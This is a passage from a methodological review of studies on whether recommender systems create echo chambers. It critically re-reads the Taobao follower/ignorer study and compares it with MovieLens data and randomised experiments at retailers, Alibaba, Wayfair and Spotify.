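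In larger groups, the same proportion of movers gives a positive score. If two groups of 300 exchange 100 members each, the index is 0.11. The average score for followers' clicks on Taobao is close to 0.10. With 20 large, equal clusters, a score of 0.10 would mean that only about 35% of users had stayed in their cluster, assuming the others spread evenly over the rest.

Warrens and van der Hoef (2019), in *Understanding partition comparison indices based on counting object pairs*, warn that values that aren't close to 0 or 1 are hard to interpret. They also show that the index mostly reflects large clusters. A cluster of 100 people contains 4,950 pairs, while a cluster of 10 contains only 45. A small group of hobbyists could therefore scatter completely with little effect on the score.

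Random variation also lowers the index. If purchases are as varied as clicks, an average of 10 purchases is about three times as noisy as an average of 100 clicks. Users near a boundary between clusters may then cross it by chance. To estimate this effect, researchers could randomly split each user's first block in half, cluster the users separately on each half, and compare the two clusterings. If this gave an index of only 0.15, an index of 0.10 between the first and last blocks would suggest fairly stable interests. But if it gave 0.8, the same 0.10 would indicate a lot of change.

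### Stable, stronger or farther apart

The table shows what happens to both indices when the six shoppers move in different ways.

| Change by the last block | Ana, Ben, Chloe | Dev, Ella, Finn | Adjusted Rand | Calinski-Harabasz, original clusters | Calinski-Harabasz, new clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 3 | 9, 10, 11 | 1 | 96 | 96 |
| Chloe and Dev swap | 1, 2, 9 | 3, 10, 11 | −0.11 | 1.3 | 96 |
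| The groups move apart | 1, 2, 3 | 13, 14, 15 | 1 | 216 | 216 |
| The groups move closer | 3, 4, 5 | 7, 8, 9 | 1 | 24 | 24 |
| Each group becomes more alike | 1.5, 2, 2.5 | 9.5, 10, 10.5 | 1 | 384 | 384 |
| Everyone moves the same way | 21, 22, 23 | 29, 30, 31 | 1 | 96 | 96 |

The adjusted Rand index is 1 whether the groups move apart, move closer or stay where they are, so it can't detect polarisation. The Calinski-Harabasz index rises when the groups move apart, but it rises even more when the members of each group become more alike. Researchers can distinguish these cases by reporting the distance between the groups' centres separately from the spread around them. In the last row, both indices are unchanged even though every shopper's interests have changed completely.

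Ge and colleagues interpret a higher adjusted Rand index and a smaller fall in the Calinski-Harabasz index as signs of reinforcement. They reason that sales campaigns and new products affect followers and ignorers alike, so greater stability among followers suggests that recommendations have strengthened their existing interests. But interests can stay the same without getting stronger, as when a shopper likes camping gear exactly as much at the end as at the start.

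Stronger interests can even make users look less stable. When Ana went from 60 clicks on tents to 95, her point moved a long way and could have crossed into another cluster. The adjusted Rand index would count that crossing as change, although her main interest had grown at the expense of the other, as the echo chamber hypothesis predicts.

### What a direct test would measure

A direct test would measure how strongly each user responds to each kind of product, and whether repeated exposure makes the strongest response stronger. Clicks alone can't show this, because they also depend on what the shop displays. In the earlier example, Ana's click rates stayed at 12% for camping gear and 10% for cookware. If the shop switches from showing her 500 products of each kind to showing her 900 camping products and 100 pieces of cookware, her camping clicks rise from 60 to 108 and her cookware clicks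 fall from 50 to 10. If all those clicks are on tents and frying pans, her point moves from (0.54, 0.46) to (0.83, 0.17), although her tastes haven't changed.

Researchers could avoid this problem by reserving a few recommendation slots at the start and end of the study for products chosen at random from each category and shown equally often in the same positions. If Ana's click rates went from 12% and 10% to 18% and 6%, that would suggest reinforcement. With only 100 showings of each kind, however, chance could easily produce a change that large, so researchers would need to combine results from thousands of users. They would also need to choose each user's leading interest from one set of showings and measure its starting strength with another. Otherwise, interests that led only because of a lucky run of clicks would seem to weaken later.

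To test whether exposure caused the change, researchers would randomly assign some users to get more recommendations similar to their past clicks and others to get a more varied selection. If exposure reinforces interests, users' strongest interests would grow more in the first group than in the second.

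## What user logs show: MovieLens and Taobao

Researchers can rarely choose what a company's customers see, so they look in its logs for existing differences, such as between people who often click on recommendations and people who rarely do. If recommendations reinforce people's interests, the first group should change in ways the second doesn't. Two studies, one of MovieLens and one of Taobao, compared such groups and gave opposite impressions of how following recommendations affects people.

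### Film fans who took the recommendations

*Exploring the filter bubble* (2014), by Nguyen, Hui and colleagues, used 17 years of data from MovieLens, according to the computing magazine Communications of the ACM. Members rate films on the site, which uses their ratings to suggest others in a list called "Top Picks for You".

In a post about the study, Nguyen (2014) explains that the researchers dropped each user's first 15 ratings because MovieLens suggests films for newcomers to rate, to learn their tastes. They also dropped the next three months of ratings, when people may still be rating films they saw before joining. They then divided the remaining ratings into blocks of ten and calculated the percentage of each user's blocks in which the user took a recommendation. When they plotted these percentages, they saw natural cut-off points at 50% and 0%, so they defined followers as users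 who took recommendations in at least half of their blocks and ignorers as users who never took any.

The researchers used descriptive tags to measure how different the films were from one another. Over time, MovieLens recommended a slightly narrower range of films, and users rated a narrower range too. But the followers' range narrowed less than the ignorers', and followers gave higher ratings. Nguyen's dissertation, *Enhancing User Experience With Recommender Systems Beyond Prediction Accuracies* (2016), reports that followers also received more varied recommendations than ignorers.

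Nguyen's explanation, quoted in the magazine, is that people don't want to take a risk on an unfamiliar film. Aridor and colleagues built the same caution into their model.

The most useful evidence comes from the ignorers, whose range narrowed even though they took no recommendations. A fall in diversity therefore isn't enough to show that a recommender caused it. The followers' advantage may not come from the recommender either, because people who take suggestions from a website may be more curious about films to begin with. The data also record when people rated a film rather than when they watched it, so someone who rates old favourites for a year and then starts rating new releases could seem to change taste without doing so.

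### How the Taobao study worked

Ge and colleagues adapted this design to shopping. They collected three logs for 86,192 Taobao users, covering 1 January to 31 May 2019. One recorded each recommended product a user saw, its position in the list and whether the user clicked on it. The other two recorded clicks and purchases anywhere in the app, including those for products that users found by searching. The researchers dropped the first two months of each log.

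The researchers sorted users by the share of recommendation pages on which each user clicked at least one product. They decided against the share of products clicked, because someone who looked at a few products, clicked most of them and never came back would count as a follower of recommendations. A share of pages has the same weakness, but they also required at least three full blocks of activity, which excludes such people.

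| | MovieLens | Taobao |
|---|---|---|
| What the logs record | Film ratings | Recommended products seen, clicks and purchases |
| Data collected | 17 years | Five months |
| What the researchers dropped | First 15 ratings and the next three months | First two months |
| Size of a block | 10 ratings | 200 recommended products seen, 100 clicks or 10 purchases |
| Followers | Took recommendations in at least 50% of blocks | Clicked on at least 80% of recommendation pages |
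| Ignorers | Never took a recommendation | Clicked on at most 20% of recommendation pages |
| Basis for comparing items | Descriptive tags | Embeddings trained on users' behaviour |

The 6,183 followers and 6,979 ignorers made up 15% of the users whose logs the researchers had collected. The study left out the other 85%, who clicked on between 20% and 80% of their recommendation pages or dropped out for other reasons. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023), a paper on Amazon's book recommendations, cites a similar criticism from Rakova and Chowdhury, who objected that the MovieLens study neglected the users in the middle. These users matter because they include most shoppers. If recommendations affect people in proportion to how often they click, users in the middle should fall between the two groups, and checking this would have been a simple test of the hypothesis.

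### The published results

Ge and colleagues used the clustering indices to test whether users' interests had become stronger. They used the content diversity of each user's recommendations to test whether narrower recommendations had caused any strengthening.

| Measure | Followers | Ignorers |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the Calinski-Harabasz index, clicks | 48.22 | 50.73 |
| Fall in the Calinski-Harabasz index, purchases | 32.74 | 35.45 |
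| Adjusted Rand index, clicks | 0.0986 | 0.0765 |
| Adjusted Rand index, purchases | 0.0648 | 0.0642 |
| Content diversity of recommendations, first block | 1.0945 | 1.0992 |
| Content diversity of recommendations, last block | 1.0882 | 1.0989 |

The Calinski-Harabasz figures use the best number of clusters for each group, and the adjusted Rand figures are averages over eleven cluster counts.

On these figures, followers' clusters stayed more cohesive than ignorers' did, and followers were more likely to stay grouped with the same users when the clusters were based on clicks. For purchases, the difference in the adjusted Rand index was not statistically significant (p = 0.53). The recommendations became less varied for followers and stayed almost the same for ignorers. Ge and colleagues concluded that Taobao tended towards an echo chamber in clicks and, more weakly, in purchases, and that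 narrower recommendations had caused this.

Their explanation is that followers give the recommender more information, so it can offer them products like those they chose before. Ignorers give it very little, so it keeps showing them a broad range of products. This is plausible, but a shop can learn more about ignorers than this explanation assumes. At least 2,452 of them made 300 or more clicks in the three months, and many of those clicks presumably followed a search. A recommender that used those clicks would have plenty of evidence about their tastes. A simpler possibility is that the system responded to followers' clicks on its own lists, as in the feedback loop with fixed tastes.

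### How much is 0.6%?

The content diversity of followers' recommendations fell by 0.0063, or about 0.6%. The fall for ignorers was 0.0003, or 0.03%. (The paper's text gives the starting average for all users as 1.0960, but its table gives 1.0969, which is the figure that matches the averages for the two groups.)

The 0.6% fall alone is a poor guide to how much the lists changed, because average distance responds weakly to changes in what a list contains. Suppose Ana sees 200 products spread evenly over 20 categories, ten in each. As in the earlier example, products in the same category are 0.2 apart and products in different categories are 1.0 apart. For the average distance to fall by 0.6%, camping gear would have to grow from 10 products to about 26, with the other categories losing about one product each. Ana might well notice that. Real distances on Taobao don't follow such a simple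 rule, so we can't infer from this example what followers actually saw.

The average also combines people who may have had very different experiences. If nine out of ten followers saw no change, diversity would have fallen by almost 6% for the rest. Ge and colleagues report that diversity varied more between users in the last block than in the first, which would fit a larger change for a minority. They could have checked this by reporting how many users' recommendations narrowed by more than, say, 5%.

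Followers' recommendations were already less varied in the first block by 0.0047, three quarters the size of the fall that followed. The recommender may have narrowed their lists during the two months that the researchers dropped, or followers may always have had narrower tastes. The logs from those months might have helped show which.

The Taobao logs contain 6.2 million showings of 5.1 million different products, so at least 77% of the products were shown only once across all 7,417 users. Any narrowing therefore didn't come from showing people the same products repeatedly. If exposure changed users' interests, it must have done so mostly through similar products. The experiments on mere exposure, in which people saw the same designs repeatedly, are therefore a less direct guide to what happens on Taobao.

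### The same number of clusters

The Calinski-Harabasz result for clicks reverses when both groups have 20 clusters. Ge and colleagues used 24 for followers and 20 for ignorers because they thought a number that didn't suit a group could distort its results. But the index falls by less when there are more clusters. Among ignorers, it fell by 50.73 with 20 clusters and by 45.69 with 24. Giving followers four extra clusters therefore reduces their fall by about five points, twice the published gap between the groups.

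The paper's tables include results for both groups at 19 to 25 clusters, so the groups can be compared more fairly across that range.

| Number of clusters | Fall in Calinski-Harabasz, followers | Fall in Calinski-Harabasz, ignorers | Adjusted Rand, followers | Adjusted Rand, ignorers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 53.50 | 52.02 | 0.1136 | 0.0780 |
| 20 | 52.21 | 50.73 | 0.1099 | 0.0756 |
| 21 | 51.12 | 49.38 | 0.1060 | 0.0734 |
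| 22 | 50.10 | 48.00 | 0.1040 | 0.0717 |
| 23 | 49.19 | 46.89 | 0.0996 | 0.0698 |
| 24 | 48.22 | 45.69 | 0.0974 | 0.0687 |
| 25 | 47.17 | 44.62 | 0.0949 | 0.0670 |

With equal numbers of clusters, the Calinski-Harabasz index falls more for followers every time, by an average of 2.0 points. Ge and colleagues don't make this comparison, which comes from re-reading the published tables. If a smaller fall indicates reinforcement, as they argue, then by this index, recommendations seem to have had the opposite effect on clicks.

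The adjusted Rand result still holds. Followers score higher than ignorers with every number of clusters, and the average gap grows from 0.022 in the published comparison to 0.032. If we again assume 20 large, equal clusters, the scores of 0.1099 and 0.0756 would mean that about 36% of followers and 31% of ignorers stayed in their cluster. So followers were somewhat more stable by this measure, although most people in both groups changed clusters.

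The two indices can disagree if followers formed tighter clusters at the start. Tighter clusters start with a higher Calinski-Harabasz score, which can then fall further, and k-means is more likely to group the same members together again later. The published table gives the drops in the scores but not the scores themselves, so readers can't tell whether this happened. Percentage drops would make the groups easier to compare.

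The Hopkins statistic gives another comparison that doesn't depend on the number of clusters. For clicks, it fell from 0.7756 to 0.7746 among followers and from 0.7728 to 0.7680 among ignorers. This fits the idea that followers started out slightly more clustered and stayed that way. But the changes are tiny, and the doubts about how the researchers calculated the statistic apply here too.

For purchases, the ranges overlap from 6 to 14 clusters. The Calinski-Harabasz index fell less for followers at 6 to 8 clusters and more at 9 or above, so it shows no consistent difference between the groups. The adjusted Rand index was higher for followers at every cluster count. The gap was considerable at 6 clusters (0.0969 against 0.0686) but never exceeded 0.0017 at 10 or more. The published average shows no difference, so it slightly understates how stable followers' purchases were.

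The case for reinforced click interests therefore rests mainly on the adjusted Rand index, which can't tell a stable interest from a growing one.

### Fifty samples of the same people

Ge and colleagues report very small p-values, such as 2 × 10⁻⁵¹ for the difference in the adjusted Rand index for clicks. A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. To calculate the p-values, they drew a random 80% of the users, computed each measure, and repeated this 50 times.

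Any two of these samples share about 80% of their ignorers, so the results vary much less than they would across 50 newly collected groups of Taobao users.

For a simple average, results from random 80% samples of one group vary only half as much as results from new groups of the full size would. A test that treats the 50 results as independent then divides that variation by the square root of 50, or about 7, so its margin of error is about 14 times too small. Using 5,000 repeats instead of 50 would add no new shoppers but would make the margin about 140 times too small.

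The error is smaller for followers, because their samples came from a larger pool, and the factor of 14 doesn't apply exactly to clustering indices. The difference in clicks may still be too large to be due to chance, but the p-values can't establish that. They are even less useful for judging whether differences of one or two thousandths in the purchase results are real.

A permutation test would be more reliable. The researchers would randomly shuffle the "follower" and "ignorer" labels among users, recalculate the difference between the groups, and repeat this thousands of times. If random labels rarely produced a difference as large as the real one, chance would be an unlikely explanation. The researchers would still have to find out how else the two groups differed.

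### Who becomes a follower?

Suppose Ana shops for camping gear all spring. Ben redecorates his kitchen in March, plans a holiday in April and looks for toys in May. The recommender can predict Ana's next click easily, so she often finds something she likes and becomes a follower. Ben's recommendations are always a few weeks out of date, so he ignores them. Researchers comparing the two find that the follower has more stable interests, but she became a follower because her interests were already stable.

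A mixture of such shoppers could produce the whole difference in clicks even if recommendations had no effect. Suppose that 50% of steady shoppers and 20% of changeable shoppers stay in their cluster, whether or not they click on recommendations. If 60% of followers and 40% of ignorers are steady, then 38% of followers and 32% of ignorers stay in their cluster. This six-point gap is about the size of the one on Taobao.

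Ge and colleagues made this problem worse by using each user's whole log to decide who was a follower. If a follower's interests changed in April and her recommendations stopped suiting her, she might click on fewer pages in May and fall below the 80% line. So the follower group would lose some of the people whose interests had changed. The researchers could have avoided this by classifying people with the two months of data they dropped and then following them from March to May.

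The Taobao researchers call their comparisons "controlled trials". In *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) reserve the word "controlled" for studies in which something outside the users' control divides them into groups. The Taobao users divided themselves, so the study is observational by that definition. Pappalardo and colleagues warn that it is hard to show causes with observational studies, because other differences between the groups may explain the results.

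Researchers can reduce this problem without running an experiment. In *A Causal View for Item-level Effect of Recommendation on User Preference* (2023), Cai, Feng and colleagues wanted to estimate how recommending one item changes a user's chance of liking another. They identified two factors that could bias the estimate, time and the user, because each affects both which items a system shows and which items people like.

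To account for time, they divided the logs into short periods. Within each period, they compared people who had already seen the first item with people who hadn't, leaving out anyone who first saw it during that period. They then matched each person with someone similar in the other group and used the match's response to estimate how the person would have responded in that group. Matching was necessary because people who had seen a given item had often seen many other recommendations and tended to like a smaller share of them.

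On Taobao, this approach would mean comparing followers and ignorers with similar ages, spending, numbers of clicks and initial ranges of interest. In the made-up example above, comparing steady shoppers only with other steady shoppers would give 50% for both groups, and the apparent effect would disappear. But matching can only remove differences that the logs record, and they may not include the fact that Ana has just joined a hiking club.

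### Clicks on recommendations count too

Even if followers and ignorers had started out identical, more stable clicks among followers wouldn't show that their interests had hardened, because clicks also depend on what Taobao displays. If Taobao showed Ana camping gear in March and again in May, her clicks on it would keep her point near its starting position, even if everything she searched for had changed. Ignorers click on few recommendations, so Taobao has less influence over where their points move.

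Recommendations appear to have supplied only part of the clicks, judging by the published totals. Users in the click analysis made about 990 clicks each, while those in the exposure analysis saw about 840 recommended products each. (The text describes browsed products as far more numerous than clicked ones, but the totals are the other way around.) Even people who clicked on every recommendation would have had to make some of their clicks elsewhere, and most people ignore most of what they see. Searches and other parts of the app probably accounted for most of the average user's clicks, though followers may well have been different.

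The researchers could have used only clicks made outside the recommendations. Their logs seem to allow this, because they record which recommended products each user clicked. The case that followers' interests had hardened would be much stronger if their searches also led them to the same kinds of product in March and May, while ignorers' searches changed.

Ge and colleagues found narrower recommendations and more stable clicks among followers, and inferred that the first had caused the second. They didn't check whether the followers whose recommendations narrowed most were also the ones whose interests moved least. Such a link wouldn't prove causation, but its absence would be strong evidence against their explanation. The two analyses also didn't use exactly the same set of people, since some users had enough clicks for one but had seen too few recommended products for the other.

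### Why purchases might look different

Ge and colleagues suggest that purchases showed a weaker effect because people can click on whatever they like but can buy only what they can afford. Stronger interests might therefore never appear in purchases.

This argument is partly reasonable, since a shopper can look at expensive tents every day without buying one. But a limited budget affects which tent she buys more than whether she buys camping gear, and Taobao has plenty of cheap camping gear. The argument also makes the hypothesis hard to test. More stable purchases among followers would have counted as evidence of an echo chamber, but without them the researchers could still say that the interests had grown stronger.

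There are other explanations. Purchase blocks contain only ten items, so chance moves users between clusters much more often. People also stop needing many products once they have bought them, so Ana's purchases might move away from tents because she now owns one. Finally, the researchers identified followers by their clicks, and someone who clicks on recommendations for fun may do most of her buying through search. Followers and ignorers would then differ little in how they buy.

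Chance is the easiest of these explanations to check. The researchers could rerun the analysis with the click logs divided into blocks of ten clicks instead of 100. If the difference between followers and ignorers nearly disappeared, the small purchase blocks would be enough to explain why purchases showed so little difference. If the difference remained, people really would seem to buy differently from the way they browse.

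### Why films might look different

The Taobao paper says that film recommendations have the opposite effect, helping users who follow them explore more. It suggests that film companies mostly promote big commercial releases, which leaves recommendation sites free to list niche films. This doesn't explain much, because Taobao also had plenty of niche products. Its recommendations included millions of different items in three months.

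The studies also disagree less than they appear to. Nguyen and colleagues' main, surprising result was that the range of films people rated narrowed less for followers than for ignorers. Ge and colleagues reported content diversity only for what Taobao recommended, not for what followers clicked on or bought, so their study has no comparable result. Followers on Taobao could have seen narrower recommendations and still bought a wider range of things than ignorers did.

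Recommendations narrowed a little in both studies, but followers got more varied lists than non-followers on MovieLens and less varied lists on Taobao. Part of this difference could come from how the researchers measured distance between items, since the recommender influenced the Taobao embedding, whereas the MovieLens tags describe the films themselves. Measuring the Taobao lists again with product descriptions would show how much of the difference remained.

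The rest of the difference between the two sites could be real. MovieLens exists to help people find films, and the University of Minnesota, which runs it, doesn't earn more when a user picks one film over another. People also rarely need a recommendation for a film they have already seen, so once a fan of war films has rated the well-known ones, the site has to recommend from a wider range. A shop can keep recommending the same kind of product, such as frying pans, as long as manufacturers keep making new ones.

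### Studies since 2020

No later study of a shop's logs seems to have repeated the comparison between followers and ignorers. Pappalardo and colleagues point out that companies own the data and are generally reluctant to share them. Yingqiang Ge worked on the Taobao study as an intern at Alibaba, and three of his co-authors were Alibaba employees. The team published its code, so someone with access to similar logs could rerun the analysis with equal numbers of clusters.

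*An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* treated content diversity as an important but incomplete sign that a system is influencing people's preferences. It therefore studied Amazon's book recommendations using Barrier-to-Exit, a measure Rakova and Chowdhury had developed on MovieLens to estimate how hard it is for users to change their preferences. The barrier rose over time among the users it examined, which would fit an echo chamber.

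But the data were people's book ratings, which don't record what Amazon showed each person. The barrier could have risen because of the recommendations, or because the catalogue and the people who review books changed over the years. The analysis also covered only people whose preferences had changed, so it can't show how many people's preferences stayed the same.

The largest remaining gap in the evidence is on light users. They were the most prone to filter bubbles in the short-video data described earlier. If the same is true of shopping, the Taobao study covered the shoppers least likely to show narrowing. But the busiest shoppers could instead be the most affected, since they see the most recommendations.

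Recent work on shopping has mostly used simulated customers instead of real ones. In their 2026 study of information cocoons, Yang and colleagues used records from two e-commerce datasets but simulated the shoppers with language models. They leave checking their findings against the behaviour of real users to future research.

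## What randomised experiments in online shops show

In a randomised experiment, a shop randomly assigns customers to groups that get different recommendations. Ana, whose interests are steady, and Ben, whose interests change every month, are equally likely to be put in either group. With hundreds of thousands of customers, the groups start out almost identical, even in things the shop's logs don't record, such as who has just joined a hiking club. If one group then buys a narrower range of products than the other, and the difference is too large to be chance, the recommendations caused it. The Taobao log study couldn't rule out other causes because its users chose for themselves whether to follow the recommendations.

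An experiment also shows what people would have found without recommendations. Wan, Kumar and Li's *How Do Product Recommendations Help Consumers Search Products?* describes a nine-week trial in 2015 at a mid-sized US retailer. Each product page recommended four similar products, but the recommendations were hidden from half the visitors. Visitors who could see them opened a recommended product's page 0.36 times per product search, on average. Visitors who couldn't see them still opened pages of products the shop would have recommended, 0.21 times per search, because they found those products in other ways. The recommendations therefore caused fewer than half of the first group's views, although from a log alone they would seem to have caused them all.

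The result also depends on what the control group sees, which can be an empty space, a list of bestsellers or recommendations from an older algorithm. In Fleder and Hosanagar's simulation, sales were more concentrated with the recommender than with no recommendations, but less concentrated than with a bestseller list.

Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, compared product pages that had recommendations with product pages that had none. They chose this comparison because they knew of no retailer that fills that space with random products or general bestsellers, which would be irrelevant to someone looking at a kettle. A homepage has to show something, so bestsellers are a more realistic alternative there.

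### Recommendations or an empty space

Lee and Hosanagar analysed a trial that one of North America's five largest retailers ran on its Canadian website for two weeks in August 2013. It covered 1,138,238 visitors and 82,290 products in 16 departments. About a tenth of visitors saw a panel of products that other viewers of the current item had also viewed, about a tenth saw a similar panel based on purchases, and the rest saw no panel. Both panels used a standard form of collaborative filtering and usually held six products.

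The researchers counted sales in each of the shop's detailed categories, such as speakers or desktop computers, and used the Gini coefficient to measure how concentrated those sales were. Across the whole shop, sales were more concentrated with either panel than without one, and most concentrated with the purchase-based panel. The table shows the Gini coefficients of purchases in six departments.

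| Department | No recommendations | Based on views | Based on purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home and pets | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Toys | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Sports and recreation | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Movies, music and books | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Groceries | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Clothing | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

Lee and Hosanagar checked these differences with a permutation test, randomly relabelling visitors 1,000 times. The same kind of test would have suited the Taobao data. The increase was statistically significant in 7 of the 16 departments for the purchase-based panel and in 4 for the view-based one. When they counted individual products instead of detailed categories, the increase was significant in all 16.

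Individual shoppers' purchases didn't narrow in the same way. Across the whole shop, the researchers found no reliable change in how many kinds of product each person bought, and the estimates for separate departments showed increases in some and decreases in others.

However, this part of the study couldn't have detected much. Only 1.5% of visitors bought anything, and most of them bought a single item, so the breadth of their purchases couldn't vary. The measure, a Gini coefficient calculated for each buyer across the shop's 963 detailed categories, was also insensitive to changes in breadth. Someone who buys equally from k categories scores 1 − k/963, so buying from one category gives 0.9990 and buying from two gives 0.9979. The average in every group was about 0.9984, or roughly one and a half categories, and the groups differed by less than a tenth of a category.

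The results for films were clearer. Sales became more concentrated in particular genres, while the average buyer bought from a wider range of genres, and both changes were significant. Action was the bestselling genre without recommendations. With the purchase-based panel, the bestselling genre was comedy, and its share of sales was 11 percentage points higher than action's share without recommendations. People also combined genres more often. This resembles the earlier example in which Ana, Ben and Chloe all turn to bestsellers.

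To see whether this happened across the shop, Lee and Hosanagar drew a network that linked two detailed categories if at least one person bought from both. With the purchase-based panel, the five bestselling categories' share of sales rose from 10.0% to 14.5%, and their average number of links rose from 36 to 52. The researchers concluded that shoppers were exploring more, but that similar shoppers were exploring the same products.

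The links are weaker evidence for this than they look. A category that sells more will tend to have more links even if nobody's range has widened. A few heavy buyers can also create most of the links. One person who buys from ten categories produces 45 links, as many as 45 people who each buy from a different pair of categories.

The trial probably also understates the feedback loop's effect over time. The retailer retrained both recommenders every three days on data from the entire website, and 77% of the visitors in the trial saw no recommendations. Most of the new data therefore came from people whose choices the panels hadn't influenced.

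### Niche products: more sales, smaller share

Recommendations can increase a niche product's sales while reducing its market share. Suppose an unusual kettle sells 100 units a month and the popular ones sell 900 between them. If recommendations raise these figures to 103 and 954, the unusual kettle's sales grow by 3%, but its share falls from 10% to 9.7%.

Lee and Hosanagar report this pattern. Purchases per visitor rose by about 5% with either panel. When the researchers ranked detailed categories from least to most popular, the running total of sales per visitor was higher with recommendations at every point in the ranking, but popular categories gained more. A small manufacturer might be content with that, since higher sales can lower its costs, unless it depends on being noticed among its competitors.

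Another table in the same paper casts some doubt on the gain in sales. The less popular three quarters of detailed categories made up 18.5% of purchases when shoppers saw no recommendations and 16.0% when they saw the purchase-based panel. If total purchases rose by only 5%, sales in those categories would have fallen by about 9%. The two analyses may have covered different categories, which could explain the conflict. Either way, the loss of market share is better established than the increase in sales.

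### What recommendations replace

Wan and colleagues studied how recommendations change the way people search a shop. Their trial covered 430,349 visitors and 573,665 product searches. A search means everything a visitor did while looking for one kind of product, such as a skirt. The shop recommended only products of the same kind, so a page for a women's top showed four other tops.

| Average per product search | Recommendations hidden | Recommendations shown |
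|---|---|---|
| Product pages viewed | 1.68 | 1.83 |
| Category pages viewed | 1.99 | 1.90 |
| Search result pages viewed | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Searches that ended in a purchase | 6.0% | 6.1% |
| Average price of products viewed | $39.35 | $39.16 |
| Price of the cheapest product viewed | $37.93 | $37.56 |

Shoppers used recommendations partly in place of browsing categories and searching. Wan and colleagues estimate that each extra view of a recommended product replaced 0.65 views of category pages and 0.12 views of search results. This could narrow what people see, because a category page lists many products that the recommender wouldn't have picked. But the differences between the groups were small, and shoppers with recommendations looked at more products.

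They also found slightly cheaper products. The most expensive product they viewed cost about the same as in the other group, so the shop wasn't simply directing everyone to its cheapest products.

Wan and colleagues conclude that recommendations helped people find products that suited them better, based on the recommender's own "affinity score", which is high when many people have viewed or bought two products together. They assumed that a product was worth more to a visitor if it had a high score with the first product she opened, then used quality and price to work out how much of that worth came from a match with her taste. People were more likely to buy products with high scores, which supports the method. But the recommender selects the four products with the highest scores, so visitors who could see its suggestions were very likely to view high-scoring products. The same result could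 also mean that shoppers stayed closer to the first product they opened, which would count as low diversity in a study of echo chambers.

### Personal recommendations or popular products

*The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on 555,800 Alibaba customers. For a random group, the company stopped using personal data to choose homepage recommendations. The algorithm could no longer draw on age, sex, past browsing or past purchases, so it relied on what was popular. The other group got the usual personal recommendations.

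Without personal data, the algorithm showed a much more concentrated set of products. *How Recommendation Affects Customer Search*, a follow-up by Yuan, Chen and colleagues to the same experiment, reports that 1,000 products received almost 90% of homepage exposure in the group without personalisation, although the platform has two billion listings. The Gini coefficient was about 0.97. Customers in this group clicked on 1.1% of the products they saw, against 4.5% in the group with personalisation.

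*The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (2023), USC Marshall's summary of the study, reports that spending through the recommendations fell by 81%. Small and niche merchants lost the most, while large, well-known ones were hardly affected. Among customers, the drop was steepest for women, newer users and people in smaller cities.

So personal recommendations spread attention over far more of the catalogue than recommendations of popular products did. This shows greater collective diversity, but not whether each customer saw a wider range of products. A feed of bestsellers could still have shown a customer more kinds of product than their personal feed did.

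### Searching around the feed

Customers who got the unpersonalised homepage searched more. Yuan and colleagues found that they looked at 7% more products in search results, clicked on 6.3% more and made 6.4% more purchases from those results. The extra searching made up for 22% of the product views lost on the homepage and 7% of the clicks, but 53% of the lost spending. Spending may have recovered most because people who search usually have something to buy in mind.

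Shoppers used search to get around a feed that didn't suit them, but mostly to get back to what they already liked. When the homepage showed fewer products in categories a customer had clicked on before, the customer searched more in those categories and typed longer, more specific queries. There was no such increase when it showed fewer products in categories the customer hadn't shown an interest in. This behaviour differs from that in models where users take whatever the system recommends and so can't escape.

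Search may therefore do little to help someone whose feed has narrowed. If Ana's homepage stops showing her tents, she'll search for them, but if it stops showing her novels before she becomes interested in them, she probably won't search for novels.

Without personal data, the homepage also showed about four times as many groceries and pieces of furniture as before, and customers then looked at about 20% more products in those categories when they searched. Their queries were more general, as if they were starting to explore. This comes close to the test proposed earlier, in which a shop shows people more of something they usually ignore and sees whether they search for it.

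The increase fits mere exposure better than it fits models in which ignored products lose their appeal. But it is weak evidence that anyone's taste changed. The grocery category includes bin bags, and a person who sees them on a homepage may just remember that she has run out. The experiment also ran for only seven hours, as Korganbekova and Zuber (2024) point out in *Balancing User Privacy and Personalization*.

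Korganbekova and Zuber report a much longer trial at Wayfair, an American online furniture shop, which ran from January 2020 to December 2021 and included 9 million customers. One group saw product lists ordered according to their own browsing, so a person who had clicked on blue dining chairs would find blue chairs near the top on her next visit. The other group always saw the bestsellers first.

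As at Alibaba, personalisation moved attention away from the most popular products. The 50 bestselling dining chairs would have filled roughly the first page of a non-personalised list, but in the personalised group their median position was 74th, on the second page. Small sellers' products rose by a median of 241 places. Customers who saw personalised lists were 10% less likely to return what they bought and 2.3% more likely to buy again in the same category.

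Korganbekova and Zuber take fewer returns and more repeat purchases as signs of a better match. The fall in returns is good evidence for this, since someone who bought a chair only because a list promoted it would be more likely to send it back. Repeat purchases are harder to interpret. A customer who liked her first two dining chairs may come back for two more, but we would also expect more purchases in the same category if personalised lists reinforced people's interests.

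### Podcasts on Spotify

The clearest experimental sign that recommendations narrow what individuals consume comes from Spotify rather than an online shop. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues studied 852,937 paying Spotify users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast there. For two weeks in spring 2019, their home screens included a row of ten "Podcasts to Try". For one group, a model chose the podcasts based mainly on each person's music listening. The other group saw the podcasts most popular among users of the same age group, gender and country.

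Personalisation increased the number of podcasts played per user by 29%. It also reduced the variety of each listener's podcasts, measured as entropy across 13 categories, by 11.5%, and made listeners 6% more different from one another. In the three-shopper example's terms, users moved towards becoming specialists. Lee and Hosanagar had found hints of the opposite, with each shopper's range staying steady or widening while purchases across all shoppers became more concentrated.

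Individual variety can only be measured for people who play podcasts. The personalised row led 36% more people to try one, so the listeners in the two groups were no longer the same kinds of people, and comparing them partly undoes the random assignment. Holtz and colleagues therefore also estimated the effect on people who would have listened in either case. Variety fell by 11.3% among these people, so the new listeners don't explain the result.

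The category labels might explain some of the fall in entropy. A podcast can have several labels, and the researchers divided each play equally among them. Someone who plays a single podcast therefore scores 2 bits if it is labelled comedy, education, family and stories, but 0 if it is labelled only comedy. If the personalised row contained more podcasts with a single label, entropy would fall even if listeners chose in the same way as before. Holtz and colleagues could not tell how much this contributed.

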